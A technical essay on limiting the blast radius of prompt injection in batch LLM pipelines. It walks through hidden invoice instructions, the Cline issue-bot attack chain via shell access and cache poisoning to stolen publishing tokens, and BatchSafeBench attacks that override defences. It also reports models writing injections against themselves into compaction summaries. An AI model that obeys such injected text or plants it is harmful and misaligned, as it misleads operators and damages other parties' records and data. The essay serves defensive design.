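# Limiting the blast radius of one compromised record in batch LLM pipelines

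## Batch pipelines and what one hostile record can do

A batch pipeline for a large language model (LLM) applies one task to many records, with little or no human attention to each. A record is one item of input, such as an invoice, a support ticket, a CV or a log line. Companies use these pipelines to extract fields from documents, sort messages and score applications. Outsiders write many of the records, so they control part of what the model reads. For example, a supplier can try to steer the model by hiding a sentence in an invoice. In a carelessly designed pipeline, that sentence can alter the results for other suppliers, expose their data or trigger a payment.

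Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices at the end of a month. They arrive as email attachments and uploads, and ordinary software converts each one into about 500 tokens of text (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads). The company's 2,000 tokens of instructions list the fields to extract, the tax rules and the account codes. In the map step, which processes each record separately, a model reads the instructions and one invoice and returns the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and account code. Code checks that the amount is a number and that the supplier exists, then updates the ledger. In the reduce step, which combines the per-record results, the job adds up the totals and a model drafts a summary for the finance department. A controller, here ordinary code, decides what runs next. Nobody reads all 10,000 invoices. The finance department reads the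 summary and perhaps a few entries that look odd.

One of the invoices is hostile. Its author has added a line addressed to the model, in white type on a white background, where a clerk won't see it.

### Four meanings of "batch"

Engineers use "batch" for several arrangements, which differ in whether text from two records ever appears in the same prompt. The batch job is the whole run over the 10,000 invoices. A batch API lets users send a model provider thousands of requests in one submission. The provider processes them when it has capacity and returns the answers later, usually at a lower price. Each request still has its own prompt, so the model call that processes invoice 17 never receives invoice 18.

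Batch prompting puts several invoices into one prompt, so that a single model call handles all of them. This reduces how often the instructions are sent. In the example, the instructions are four times as long as an invoice, and a separate call for each invoice would send the instructions 10,000 times. But batching also puts a hostile invoice in the same prompt as other invoices, where it can include instructions about them.

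The model server forms the inference batch by computing separate requests together to keep its processors busy. The company running the job does not usually choose which requests go into the batch, and some may come from other customers. Each request keeps its own text, though sharing hardware has subtler effects.

When an engineer says "we process invoices in batches of 50", security reviewers have to find out whether that means 50 requests in one upload or 50 invoices in one prompt.

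### Prompt injection and the limits of filters

Prompt injection is text in the data that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its operator. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists attackers' goals: unauthorised use of the system's tools, theft of data, a distorted answer, or a system that exhausts its resources. An invoice could contain instructions aimed at any of these, such as to copy other suppliers' bank details into a notes field, or to write an answer so long that the job exhausts its budget. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, attackers have already used such attacks to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant.

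The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden line ordering it to approve the candidate for interview, no built-in boundary separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's text.

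David C therefore uses another idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking whose authority a request carries before acting on it. An LLM can't make that check reliably, because the request and any claim about who made it arrive as the same kind of text. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

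That argument is based on how the models work and doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Training could make successful injections very rare without giving the model a firm boundary between instruction and data. David C allows for something like this, since he says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection.

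Filtering records before they reach the model helps, but an attacker can rephrase an attack endlessly, so a list of forbidden phrases fails quickly. Many filters use a second language model as the detector. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that this makes attacks harder, because the attacker must now deceive two models, but it offers no guarantee. Researchers have also shown that attackers who adapt their text to a published defence can usually get past it. Filters also flag honest records by mistake. If a filter wrongly flags one honest invoice in a hundred, it sends about 100 of the 10,000 to a person for review, and people who review long queues start approving things they should not.

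### How often injection succeeds today

The laboratories publish test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan collected the attacks in public competitions and kept those that transferred well between models. The results show the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, measured without Anthropic's special protections against injection.

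| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, shows that the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade to Fable in November, so the top row describes the previous version.

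A hostile invoice is an indirect attack, meaning that the malicious text arrives inside material such as an email or an uploaded file. In OpenAI's own tests, which are not comparable with Gray Swan's, indirect attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, typed by the user, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time.

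These rates are low, and in July's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But in the September card's tests across 110 browser scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.09% of attempts with safeguards off and in none with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines a detector for injected text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. It is part of Anthropic's own products, so a company that calls the model from its own pipeline code has to supply an equivalent.

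Results change far more when the attacker can practise. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. Against Opus 5, 90.93% of its attempts succeeded, compared with the 0.4% shown in the table for a single attempt. Anthropic's injection detector cut that to 18.21%, but the attacker still got through at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes the set-up as highly permissive, which is fair because a real attacker seldom knows the target system and repeated failures may attract notice. But a supplier has some of the same advantages, since anyone can rehearse against a publicly available model and a supplier learns from each payment whether last month's wording worked.

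Gray Swan's scenarios count an attack as successful only if it causes irreversible harm, such as stolen data, destroyed files or unintended transactions. Making a model report the wrong amount for an invoice would not count, although that may be all a dishonest supplier wants. Fable 5.1's 0.0% after 15 attempts in the tool-use scenarios is therefore encouraging about theft and sabotage but is little evidence that it would resist false entries. A cheap model is attractive for a job with 10,000 short, repetitive calls. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for such workloads and prices 90% below its predecessor for prompts up to 100,000 tokens, resists injection better than any earlier Haiku. On the Gray Swan benchmark it remains weaker than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5,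 mostly in tasks where the model operates a graphical screen, which an invoice job doesn't require.

### Why scale matters

A small success rate means something different in a job that reads thousands of records. Suppose that m of them are hostile and that each succeeds with probability p. One hostile record fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all m fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and at least one succeeds with probability

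1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p = 1% and m = 100, this comes to 63%. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers it to about 10%, but 1,000 hostile records at that lower rate bring it back to 63%. In the running example m is 1, so the risk in a single run is just p. But the job runs every month, and at p = 1% a supplier who sends one freshly worded hostile invoice each month has an 11% chance of succeeding at least once within a year.

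Independence is a strong assumption, and it does not quite hold even in Gray Swan's results. With a 0.6% chance per attempt, Fable 5 would have a failure rate of 8.6% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate is 6.5%. This is probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so extra attempts on the hard ones add little to the failure rate.

Copies of one attack violate the independence assumption much more badly. Anthropic gives the example of a malicious email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. In the extreme case, a given text works on the model either always or never, and a randomly chosen text works with probability 1%. A hundred copies then have a 1% chance of any success, compared with 63% for independent attacks, but if one copy succeeds, they all do. The expected number of compromised records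 is mp = 1 in both cases. When independent attacks succeed, they typically compromise one or two records, which a pipeline might absorb, whereas successful copies make all hundred records fail in the same direction. An attacker who has tested the text beforehand makes that outcome much more likely.

The formula also covers only whether an attack succeeds. At these volumes, a company has to expect that a hostile record will eventually get through, so it is more useful to ask how far the damage would spread.

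### Blast radius, least privilege and interference

The blast radius of a compromised record is everything it can change, disclose or trigger beyond its own result. We can determine it for the hostile invoice by answering four questions.

- Which other results change? The invoice might alter the amounts extracted from its neighbours, or tilt the totals and the summary.
- What data leaks? The model call that reads it may also hold other suppliers' prices, the company's instructions or a password.
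- Which actions does it trigger? Depending on the tools within reach, the answer runs from nothing at all to ledger entries, emails and payments.
- How long does the effect last? A bad answer may vanish with the run. A false ledger entry stays until somebody corrects it, and injected text that the job copies into a supplier's file can reach the model again next month.

What one hostile record can do depends on the pipeline at least as much as on the attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches a company's files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. In a naive version, one malicious file can direct the agent to read any other file and send its contents to the attacker. In a safer version, a separate model call reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. If the same malicious text fools that model, it can at most get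 its own file counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real invoice.

The safer version applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that each part of a system should hold only the permissions its task requires. The rule matters more when anyone can trick that part into misusing its permissions. David C relays a version for LLMs from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier may submit an invoice to the company but may not write to its ledger or read a competitor's prices, so a model call that reads the invoice should have no permissions beyond the supplier's. The same reasoning supports dividing workers and storage into cells, independent copies that each serve only part of the records.

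The first of the four questions has an exact form. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the records and Yⱼ for the result that the pipeline gives for record j. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so Yⱼ can vary between runs on identical input, and one has to compare distributions instead of single answers. Now replace record i with another text, xᵢ′, and hold everything else fixed. Record i interferes with record j if, for some replacement and some possible result y,

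P(Yⱼ = y | x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) ≠ P(Yⱼ = y | x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ).

Suppose the pipeline books invoice 18 to the travel account in 98% of runs when invoice 17 is honest, but in 70% of runs when invoice 17 contains the hidden line. Invoice 17 then interferes with invoice 18, shifting the rate by 28 percentage points. Comparing one run of each kind would often miss this, because both would most likely book invoice 18 to travel. It could also raise a false alarm, because two runs on the same honest invoices sometimes differ.

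Interference covers only results. An invoice that causes the pipeline to send a price list to an outsider but leaves every other entry correct has a large blast radius and, by this definition, causes no interference. Interference is also not always an attack. If invoices 17 and 18 come from the same supplier and have the same number, a duplicate check should flag invoice 18 because of what invoice 17 contains. If the check compares only invoice numbers and not suppliers, a hostile supplier who can guess a competitor's invoice numbers may be able to exploit it.

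## Tracing the paths from one record to the others

One invoice can interfere with another only if something connects them, such as a prompt that holds both or a credential that covers both ledger rows. A team can look for these connections before trying any attacks by drawing the pipeline as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows, and marking every point that can be reached from one record by following the arrows.

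### Drawing the graph

The points, or nodes, are the records, model calls, credentials, stores, caches and combined outputs, plus whatever uses those outputs later, including people and next month's run. An arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A could use it to change B. Invoice 17 has an arrow to the model call that reads it. That call has arrows to the result it writes and to every credential it can use, and each credential has arrows to everything its holder can change. The tracing is then mechanical:

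1. Mark the hostile record.
2. Mark every node that an arrow reaches from a marked node.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. Remove the record itself and its own result. What remains is the record's possible blast radius, leaks aside.

Finding leaks takes a second pass, because stolen data travels towards the hijacked model call, not away from it. This pass involves listing what each marked model call or program can read, then checking whether the arrows lead from there to an outlet, a place where an outsider can see the data, such as an outgoing email or a web request. Data can leak only if the call or program can read it and has a path to an outlet.

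Invoices that the pipeline treats alike can share one trace, so 10,000 invoices don't each need their own, provided that the trace starts from the invoice that can affect the most results. An invoice near the start of a long session can affect more results than one near the end.

It also helps to label each arrow with what can pass along it. If the program accepts only one of 40 account codes from a model call, a hostile invoice can still cause the model to return a false code, but no other text can get through. An arrow that carries free text can carry a new instruction to the next model.

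Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, already work like this. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a tool that starts from an entry point and a declared target, lists every path between them that the evidence supports, and identifies the cuts that would break those paths. Each arrow should likewise rest on a configuration line, a log entry or a test, and so should each decision to leave an arrow out.

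Asking a language model to draw the graph from the logs is risky. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) points out that the model also reads the injected text, which can trick it into naming the wrong source for an action. The paper's defence is designed on the assumption that this will happen, and it compares two graphs to look for the manipulation. A batch pipeline repeats the same few steps, so ordinary code can usually build the graph from configuration files and request logs.

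### Seven paths to look for

A compromised record can affect the model's answer for any other record in the same prompt. An invoice near the top is no safer than one near the bottom, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes its first answer. Separators between invoices don't isolate them either, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. The best evidence of a path between two invoices is a logged request to the model that contains both invoice numbers.

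A reused agent session has a similar effect over time, because the model receives the earlier conversation again at each step. An invoice from the morning can therefore affect one from the afternoon. In the running example, a fresh call for one invoice has about 2,500 tokens of input. If the logged input grows from call to call, it still contains old invoices. A sudden drop doesn't prove that they are gone, because many agents use compaction, in which an agent that is running out of space summarises everything so far and continues from the summary (Willison, 2026). Willison also relays an OpenAI report that some models in training had written injections against themselves into these summaries. A summary can therefore carry an instruction forward after the original text is gone.

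A shared credential matters because an attacker who can't steal it may still get the model to misuse it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives the example of changing the account that receives a payout. A team can test this path by using the job's credential for invoice 17 to try to change invoice 18's row in a copy of the ledger. If the change goes through, the path is open, even if the prompt tells the model to stay within its own invoice.

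Shared storage and caches connect jobs that never call each other whenever one job can write to a file path or cache key that another job reads. Teams easily miss caches because they think of them as a way to save time rather than a way for data to pass between jobs. A job may also be able to write to a cache that doesn't appear in its own code.

The reduce step is meant to let each record affect the total, because the total is calculated from their amounts. Changing one amount in a test run and checking that the total changes confirms this path. Tracing what uses the total afterwards is more useful, because a compromised record could do more harm if a program releases money when the total falls below a limit than if a person reads the total in a report.

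Free text that a later model reads gives an injection another opportunity to work. Any output field that can hold a sentence, such as "notes" or "reason", is a possible path if a later prompt includes it. Intermediate steps can hide the connection. In a test in *Causality Laundering* (2026), an email contained an order to wire $50,000. The agent passed the email's text through a formatting tool and used the result in an outgoing message. A check on the individual calls allowed this because the text appeared to come from an approved tool. A check that followed the graph back through the formatting tool to the email blocked it.

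A record can reach the next run through memory. The job may save worked examples, supplier profiles or a list of past corrections, and next month's prompts may include them. This path can be found by listing every store that the job writes to and checking which of them any later run reads. The graph needs separate nodes for the next run, or it will show the record's effect ending when the job does.

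An operator can test several of these paths together by putting a harmless invented word in the notes of a test invoice, running the job twice and searching all the logged prompts and stored files for that word. Finding it elsewhere proves that a path is open. Its absence is weaker evidence that the paths are closed, because a model may have paraphrased the note or happened to leave the word out.

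### The Cline case

On December 21, 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added an automatic job to its GitHub repository in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue (a bug report or request) and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the job copied the issue's title into the prompt. Each issue was a record written by an outsider, and the job processed issues one at a time, much as a map step does.

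According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the job could read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no credentials for publishing software. However, the model could run shell commands, and the job shared a build cache with a job that published a test version of Cline every night. A build cache stores downloaded components so that the next build doesn't have to fetch them again.

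Traced from the issue, the path looks like this:

issue title → model call → shell commands → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing tokens → package registry → users' computers

An attacker writes a title that persuades the model to run a program, which replaces components in the cache with altered ones. That night the release job, which holds the publishing tokens, loads the altered components and runs the attacker's code. The tokens for the nightly version were as powerful as those for the main one. The security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026) that two extension marketplaces tied each token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension. On npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, the nightly and main versions of Cline's command-line tool were the same package.

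Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page that Cline used to check its work didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. On February 11 Cline told Khan that it had revoked every old token. On February 17 an unknown party used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

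The incident did little damage, and the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates it as low severity. The only change to the package was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. However, Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the same weakness could have put a backdoor into Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installs.

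Accounts of the case often confuse what Khan demonstrated with what the thief did. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key, and Claude ran the planted program in every attempt. He didn't attack Cline's own repository. He based his account of the later steps on how GitHub's cache works and on his own tool, which he had already used to show the same weakness elsewhere.

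Cline has confirmed that the bot was vulnerable, that the two jobs shared a cache and that someone used the exposed token. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but not how the thief did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method.

The circumstantial evidence for the bot route is strong. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account that Khan says isn't his had opened the issue in Cline's real repository on January 28, with a title modelled on Khan's public tests. Between January 31 and February 3, Cline's nightly job failed in a way Khan recognised as a trace of his own tool. On February 10, an anonymous correspondent told him they had working Cline credentials. Bargury couldn't recover the program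 the January issue tried to run, so the link between that issue and the token is an inference.

If the thief used the bot, the theft almost certainly happened before Khan published his disclosure, while his private report was still unanswered, because the bot was gone within half an hour of publication. The package appeared eight days after the disclosure, which makes it look as though someone read his article and then attacked.

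#### What the permissions left out

The path from the bot to the publishing tokens ran through shell access, which the GitHub permissions didn't cover, and through a cache that every job on the main branch could write to. A check of the bot's permissions would have shown read access to the code and write access to issues, neither of which leads to the tokens. Cline wrote in its post-mortem that giving a model shell access in a job like this is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

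This is a problem for methods that start from permissions. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in LLM agents, describes graph methods that define an action's scope as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. Such a graph is a sensible first draft, but for Cline's bot it would have omitted the most important arrow. The same gap appeared in a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a set of web-development libraries. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* explains that a job marked read-only still wrote to the cache because its permission settings did not control cache writes. Logs may not reveal the missing arrow either. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that GitHub's audit log never recorded the harmful write.

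An attacker may also have a path that bypasses a control. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release, but the stolen token worked directly with npm, so its holder could skip the approval.

#### Where one cut would have worked

Cline's chain had no branches, so any of several cuts would have broken it. Removing shell access, which sorting issues doesn't require, would have stopped it at the second arrow. But the single cut that best protects the publishing tokens is to stop the release job from loading anything from the shared cache, even if an attacker gets into another job. The TanStack attacker came in through a proposed code change, so removing a bot's shell access would not have stopped that attack. Separate tokens for the nightly version would have helped less, because a thief could still have published a harmful nightly release.

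Cline made the first two cuts, and GitHub closed much of this route for everyone in June 2026 by making the main branch's cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger. Similar chains still turn up. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reported one that began with the bot that labels issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Worty and Madder say it gave them control over what OpenAI could publish. But Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, notes that the pair extracted access tokens in their own test environment, under looser settings than OpenAI's, and didn't prove the whole chain against the original set-up. The tokens were in the process that ran the agent, never in the agent's own environment, so a list of what the agent had been given would have missed them too. OpenAI replaced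 the agent with a model call that can't run commands.

### What the hostile invoice reaches in a naive design

Now suppose the company builds its invoice job for convenience. It puts 50 invoices in each of 200 prompts. Four workers handle 50 prompts each, and each keeps one agent session open throughout. The model writes to the ledger itself, with a credential that can read and change any row, and it can email suppliers about unclear invoices. All four workers share a cache of suppliers' account codes, which the model can update. A second model reads the totals and a free-text note on each invoice, then drafts the summary. Finally, the first model picks 20 invoices as worked examples for next month's prompts.

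The hostile invoice is in the second worker's eleventh prompt, along with 49 others. That worker's session has already processed 500 invoices and has 1,950 left after this prompt. If the four workers work at the same pace, the other three together have 5,850 invoices left after their current prompts.

| What the invoice can change | Path | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the same prompt | Shared prompt | 49 |
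| Later results in the same session | Reused session | 1,950 |
| Later results from the other workers | Supplier cache | 5,850 |
| Other ledger rows for this month | Shared credential | 9,999 |
| The total and the summary | Reduce step, free-text notes | 2 |
| Results in next month's run | Saved examples | 10,000 |

The first three rows add up to 7,849 results that the invoice could affect as the pipeline produces them. The credential also exposes the rest of the month's results, because it allows changes to rows that the job has already written. It allows changes to rows from earlier months too, which the table leaves out. Next month's count assumes that the run is the same size and that the hostile invoice is chosen as an example.

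A compromised invoice could also expose data and trigger actions. The session may still hold the text of 549 other invoices, and the credential can read the whole ledger. Since the model can send email, it could leak competitors' prices. If the payment system pays whatever the ledger lists, false payments are possible too.

These numbers are upper limits. An attacker would have to plant a wrong code for every supplier to affect all 5,850 results through the cache, and the finance department would probably notice. A dishonest supplier is more likely to change one row, and the count is the number of rows that supplier could choose from.

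Unlike Cline's chain, this graph has several routes to the same place, so a single repair may achieve little. If the company gives each invoice its own prompt and a fresh session but leaves the credential alone, the hostile invoice can still change all 9,999 other rows. If it instead takes the credential away from the model and lets code write the rows, 7,849 rows remain within reach, because the code would write the wrong results unchanged. Menger's theorem, from graph theory, gives the smallest number of intermediate nodes that a team must remove to separate the record from the target. If no arrow joins the two directly, that number equals the largest number of paths between them that share no intermediate node, so two such paths require at least two removals.

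In the invoice job, every path starts at the model call that reads the hostile invoice. The company can't remove that call, because the job is to read invoices, but it can remove the paths from that call to the other records.

Some of those arrows are more dangerous than others because they don't depend on hijacking a second model. Once the hostile invoice has hijacked its model call, the ledger credential works every time, and so does a false entry in the supplier cache, because the other workers treat it as correct. An instruction hidden in the notes field has to hijack the summarising model as well. If each model follows its injected instruction with probability 1% and the two events are independent, the attacker can misuse the credential in one attempt out of 100 but hijacks the summarising model in only one out of 10,000. The gap shrinks if both steps use the same model, since wording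 that works on it once may well work again. In Khan's version of the Cline attack, only the first step had to hijack a model, and every later step relied on ordinary software working as designed.

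## One record or several in each model call

The hostile invoice can affect another supplier's result most directly through a shared prompt. A company can remove that path by giving each invoice its own model call, containing only the instructions and that invoice. Many companies group records instead, because grouping saves money and barely worsens the answers in ordinary tests.

### Why companies group records

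Teads, an advertising company, uses a model to tag ad titles by topic, sentiment and similar features. A typical title has about 12 words, while the instructions take up about 8,500 tokens. When the company sent one title per call, the unchanging instructions made up 94% of the input it paid for. *PromptPack* (Koralewski, Barlier and colleagues, 2026) reports that putting 20 titles in each prompt cut the cost by 89% and the time per 1,000 titles from 71 seconds to 28. The speedup was less than 20-fold because the model still had to write a separate answer for every title. The program that predicts clicks from the tags worked as well as before.

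*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that people had already classified, with 1 to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. At 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy and cost over 80% less to run. Two OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points when the prompt held a very large group of tweets.

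Grouping works less well for other tasks than for short texts such as tweets and ad titles. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) increased the group size from 1 to 64 on three Qwen3 models and found that accuracy eventually dropped sharply, most of all on the smallest model. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a study of prompt injection techniques, used a model to label attack texts. The model found fewer techniques in each text when a call contained four or eight texts, so the study ran the full job one text at a time.

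None of these accuracy tests included a record written to hijack the others, and an average accuracy score would hardly reveal one. If a hostile invoice in a group of 20 made the results for the other 19 wrong, accuracy over the 10,000 invoices would fall by 0.19 percentage points, about a tenth of the loss that Pipal and colleagues treat as safe.

### How one record changes another's answer

Records in one prompt influence each other even when none of them is compromised, and an attacker exploits this same influence. It can also improve accuracy. In the tweet tests, several models became better at identifying topics as the groups grew, possibly because the other tweets made the boundaries between categories clearer. *SCBO* (2026), which groups related questions in LLM-based social surveys, also got better accuracy from groups than from single questions, with the best results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash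 at around 8 to 16 questions.

One record can affect the answer for another through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes the next one. While the model writes the answer for invoice 18, it can use the text of invoice 17 as readily as the company's instructions. In *Efficient but Vulnerable*, Yue and Yao (2025) traced this inside a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B. They took prompts in which one question carried an instruction to add a phrase to "every answer" and made copies that limited the instruction to "this answer". They ran the model on each copy and saved the output of every attention head, one of the many small components that carry out attention. Then they reran the original prompt, replacing the heads' outputs with the saved ones, one head at a time. A few heads had a much larger effect than the rest on whether the model wrote the injected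 phrase, and those heads attended mostly to the injected instruction. The experiment covered only five instructions, so other attacks may work through other heads.

Marking where each record starts and ends doesn't separate it from the others, because the model still reads all of them. Koralewski and colleagues wrap each ad title in XML tags and state that their system entirely removes "context bleeding" between items. But when they replaced the tags with a plain numbered list, the click predictor scored the same on their production model, so the tags don't explain why quality held up. The tags do help ordinary code match answers to records. If the code also escapes special characters, a record can't close its own tag and be read as part of the surrounding prompt.

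### BatchSafeBench

Yue and Yao also built BatchSafeBench, a benchmark that measures how often one hostile question changes the answers to others in the same prompt. They used GPT-4o to generate attack instructions, removed similar ones by hand and kept 150. Fifty are content attacks, which add something to every answer, such as an advertisement or a link to a phishing site. The other 100, half for mathematics and half for reading comprehension, are reasoning attacks, which change how the model works out or presents its answers, such as by subtracting 1 from every number.

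Yue and Yao took 200 questions from each of two public test sets, GSM8K for mathematics and HotpotQA for reading comprehension, and divided them into 80 groups of five. They paired each group with the 50 content attacks and 50 reasoning attacks for its subject, which gave 8,000 test prompts. In each prompt, they added the attack instruction to one randomly chosen question. GPT-4o then counted how many answers to each prompt had followed the attack, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers 98.5% of the time.

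The table shows the average percentage of answers that followed the attack. The last two columns are for groups of five questions, with an added instruction before the questions to treat each one as a separate request from a different person. In the last column, the attacker also tells the model to ignore that defence.

| Model | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 | With defence | Defence countermanded |
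|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 91.9% | 46.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 92.3% | 52.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 69.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.8% | 75.3% | 55.4% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0% | 59.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.8% | 58.7% | 57.6% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (100 prompts) | 96.8% | 94.6% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

The judge counted up to five altered answers in a group of five, so the rates appear to include the answer to the hostile question itself. If the attack always altered that answer, the rate among the other four answers would still be very high, at about 91% for GPT-4o and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

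Reasoning attacks reduced accuracy the most. On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 24.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 96.2% to 38.4%. Content attacks left most answers correct but added the attacker's text next to them. None of the models warned that one question was written to change the answers to the others.

Doubling the group size barely lowered the attack's success rate on the larger models. An attacker therefore gains from larger groups, because nine neighbours are at risk instead of four and each is about as likely to change. The attack's position mattered more than the group size. The attack worked best in the first question and better in the last than in the middle, with a difference of up to 27% between the first and middle positions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that sorts invoices by supplier name or arrival time may let a supplier influence its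 invoice's position in the group.

When Yue and Yao replaced the content attacks with hateful statements, success fell to 30.9% on GPT-4o and 10.1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it stayed at 95.1% on DeepSeek-R1. The lower rates offer little reassurance for the invoice job, where an attack could be an ordinary sentence about rounding or account codes.

#### How well the defences worked

The instruction to treat questions separately nearly eliminated the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when the attacker tried to override it. It roughly halved the success rate on GPT-4o, but most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker tried to override it. It helped much less on the small open models, even before the attacker responded. The instruction adds few tokens and is worth including, but its effect varies so much between models that a company can't assume it will work on the one it uses.

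Yue and Yao's other defence was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state after the last token of the prompt to predict whether the group contains an attack. The probe was right 98.1% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B and 94.3% for Qwen2.5 7B on attack instructions it had seen in training. Its reported accuracy was 93.2% and 92.1% on attacks it had not seen in training. The detailed Llama results in that second test are identical to Qwen's in the first, which looks like a copying error, so the Qwen figures are safer to quote.

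A pipeline could rerun any flagged group one record at a time, so a false alarm would require some extra calls rather than human review. However, the probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies normally have only for models they run themselves. Yue and Yao also didn't test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

#### What the results mean for current models

All of these models are old, and nobody seems to have published BatchSafeBench results for current ones. They would probably do better, given their results in Gray Swan's tests, although those tests don't count false entries.

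BatchSafeBench may also have produced higher rates than an invoice job would, because it puts the hostile text inside a user's question, and models are supposed to follow users' instructions. An invoice is a document to be read, so a well-trained model should be more likely to ignore orders inside it. A company that wants to group records should measure the rate on its own model and documents, because neither the old figures nor Gray Swan's can replace that measurement.

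Some recent evidence suggests that neighbouring text still matters. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models that refuse a harmful question on its own, including GPT-5.3-Chat and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, refuse it less often when it appears among benign ones. The study covers the answers to the harmful question, not the answers to the benign ones, so it doesn't replace a retest.

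### What grouping saves

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the saving, which is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of records, r the tokens in each record, P the tokens of shared instructions and b the number of records per prompt. The job makes N/b calls, each with P tokens of instructions, and reads every record once. Its total input is

N(r + P/b).

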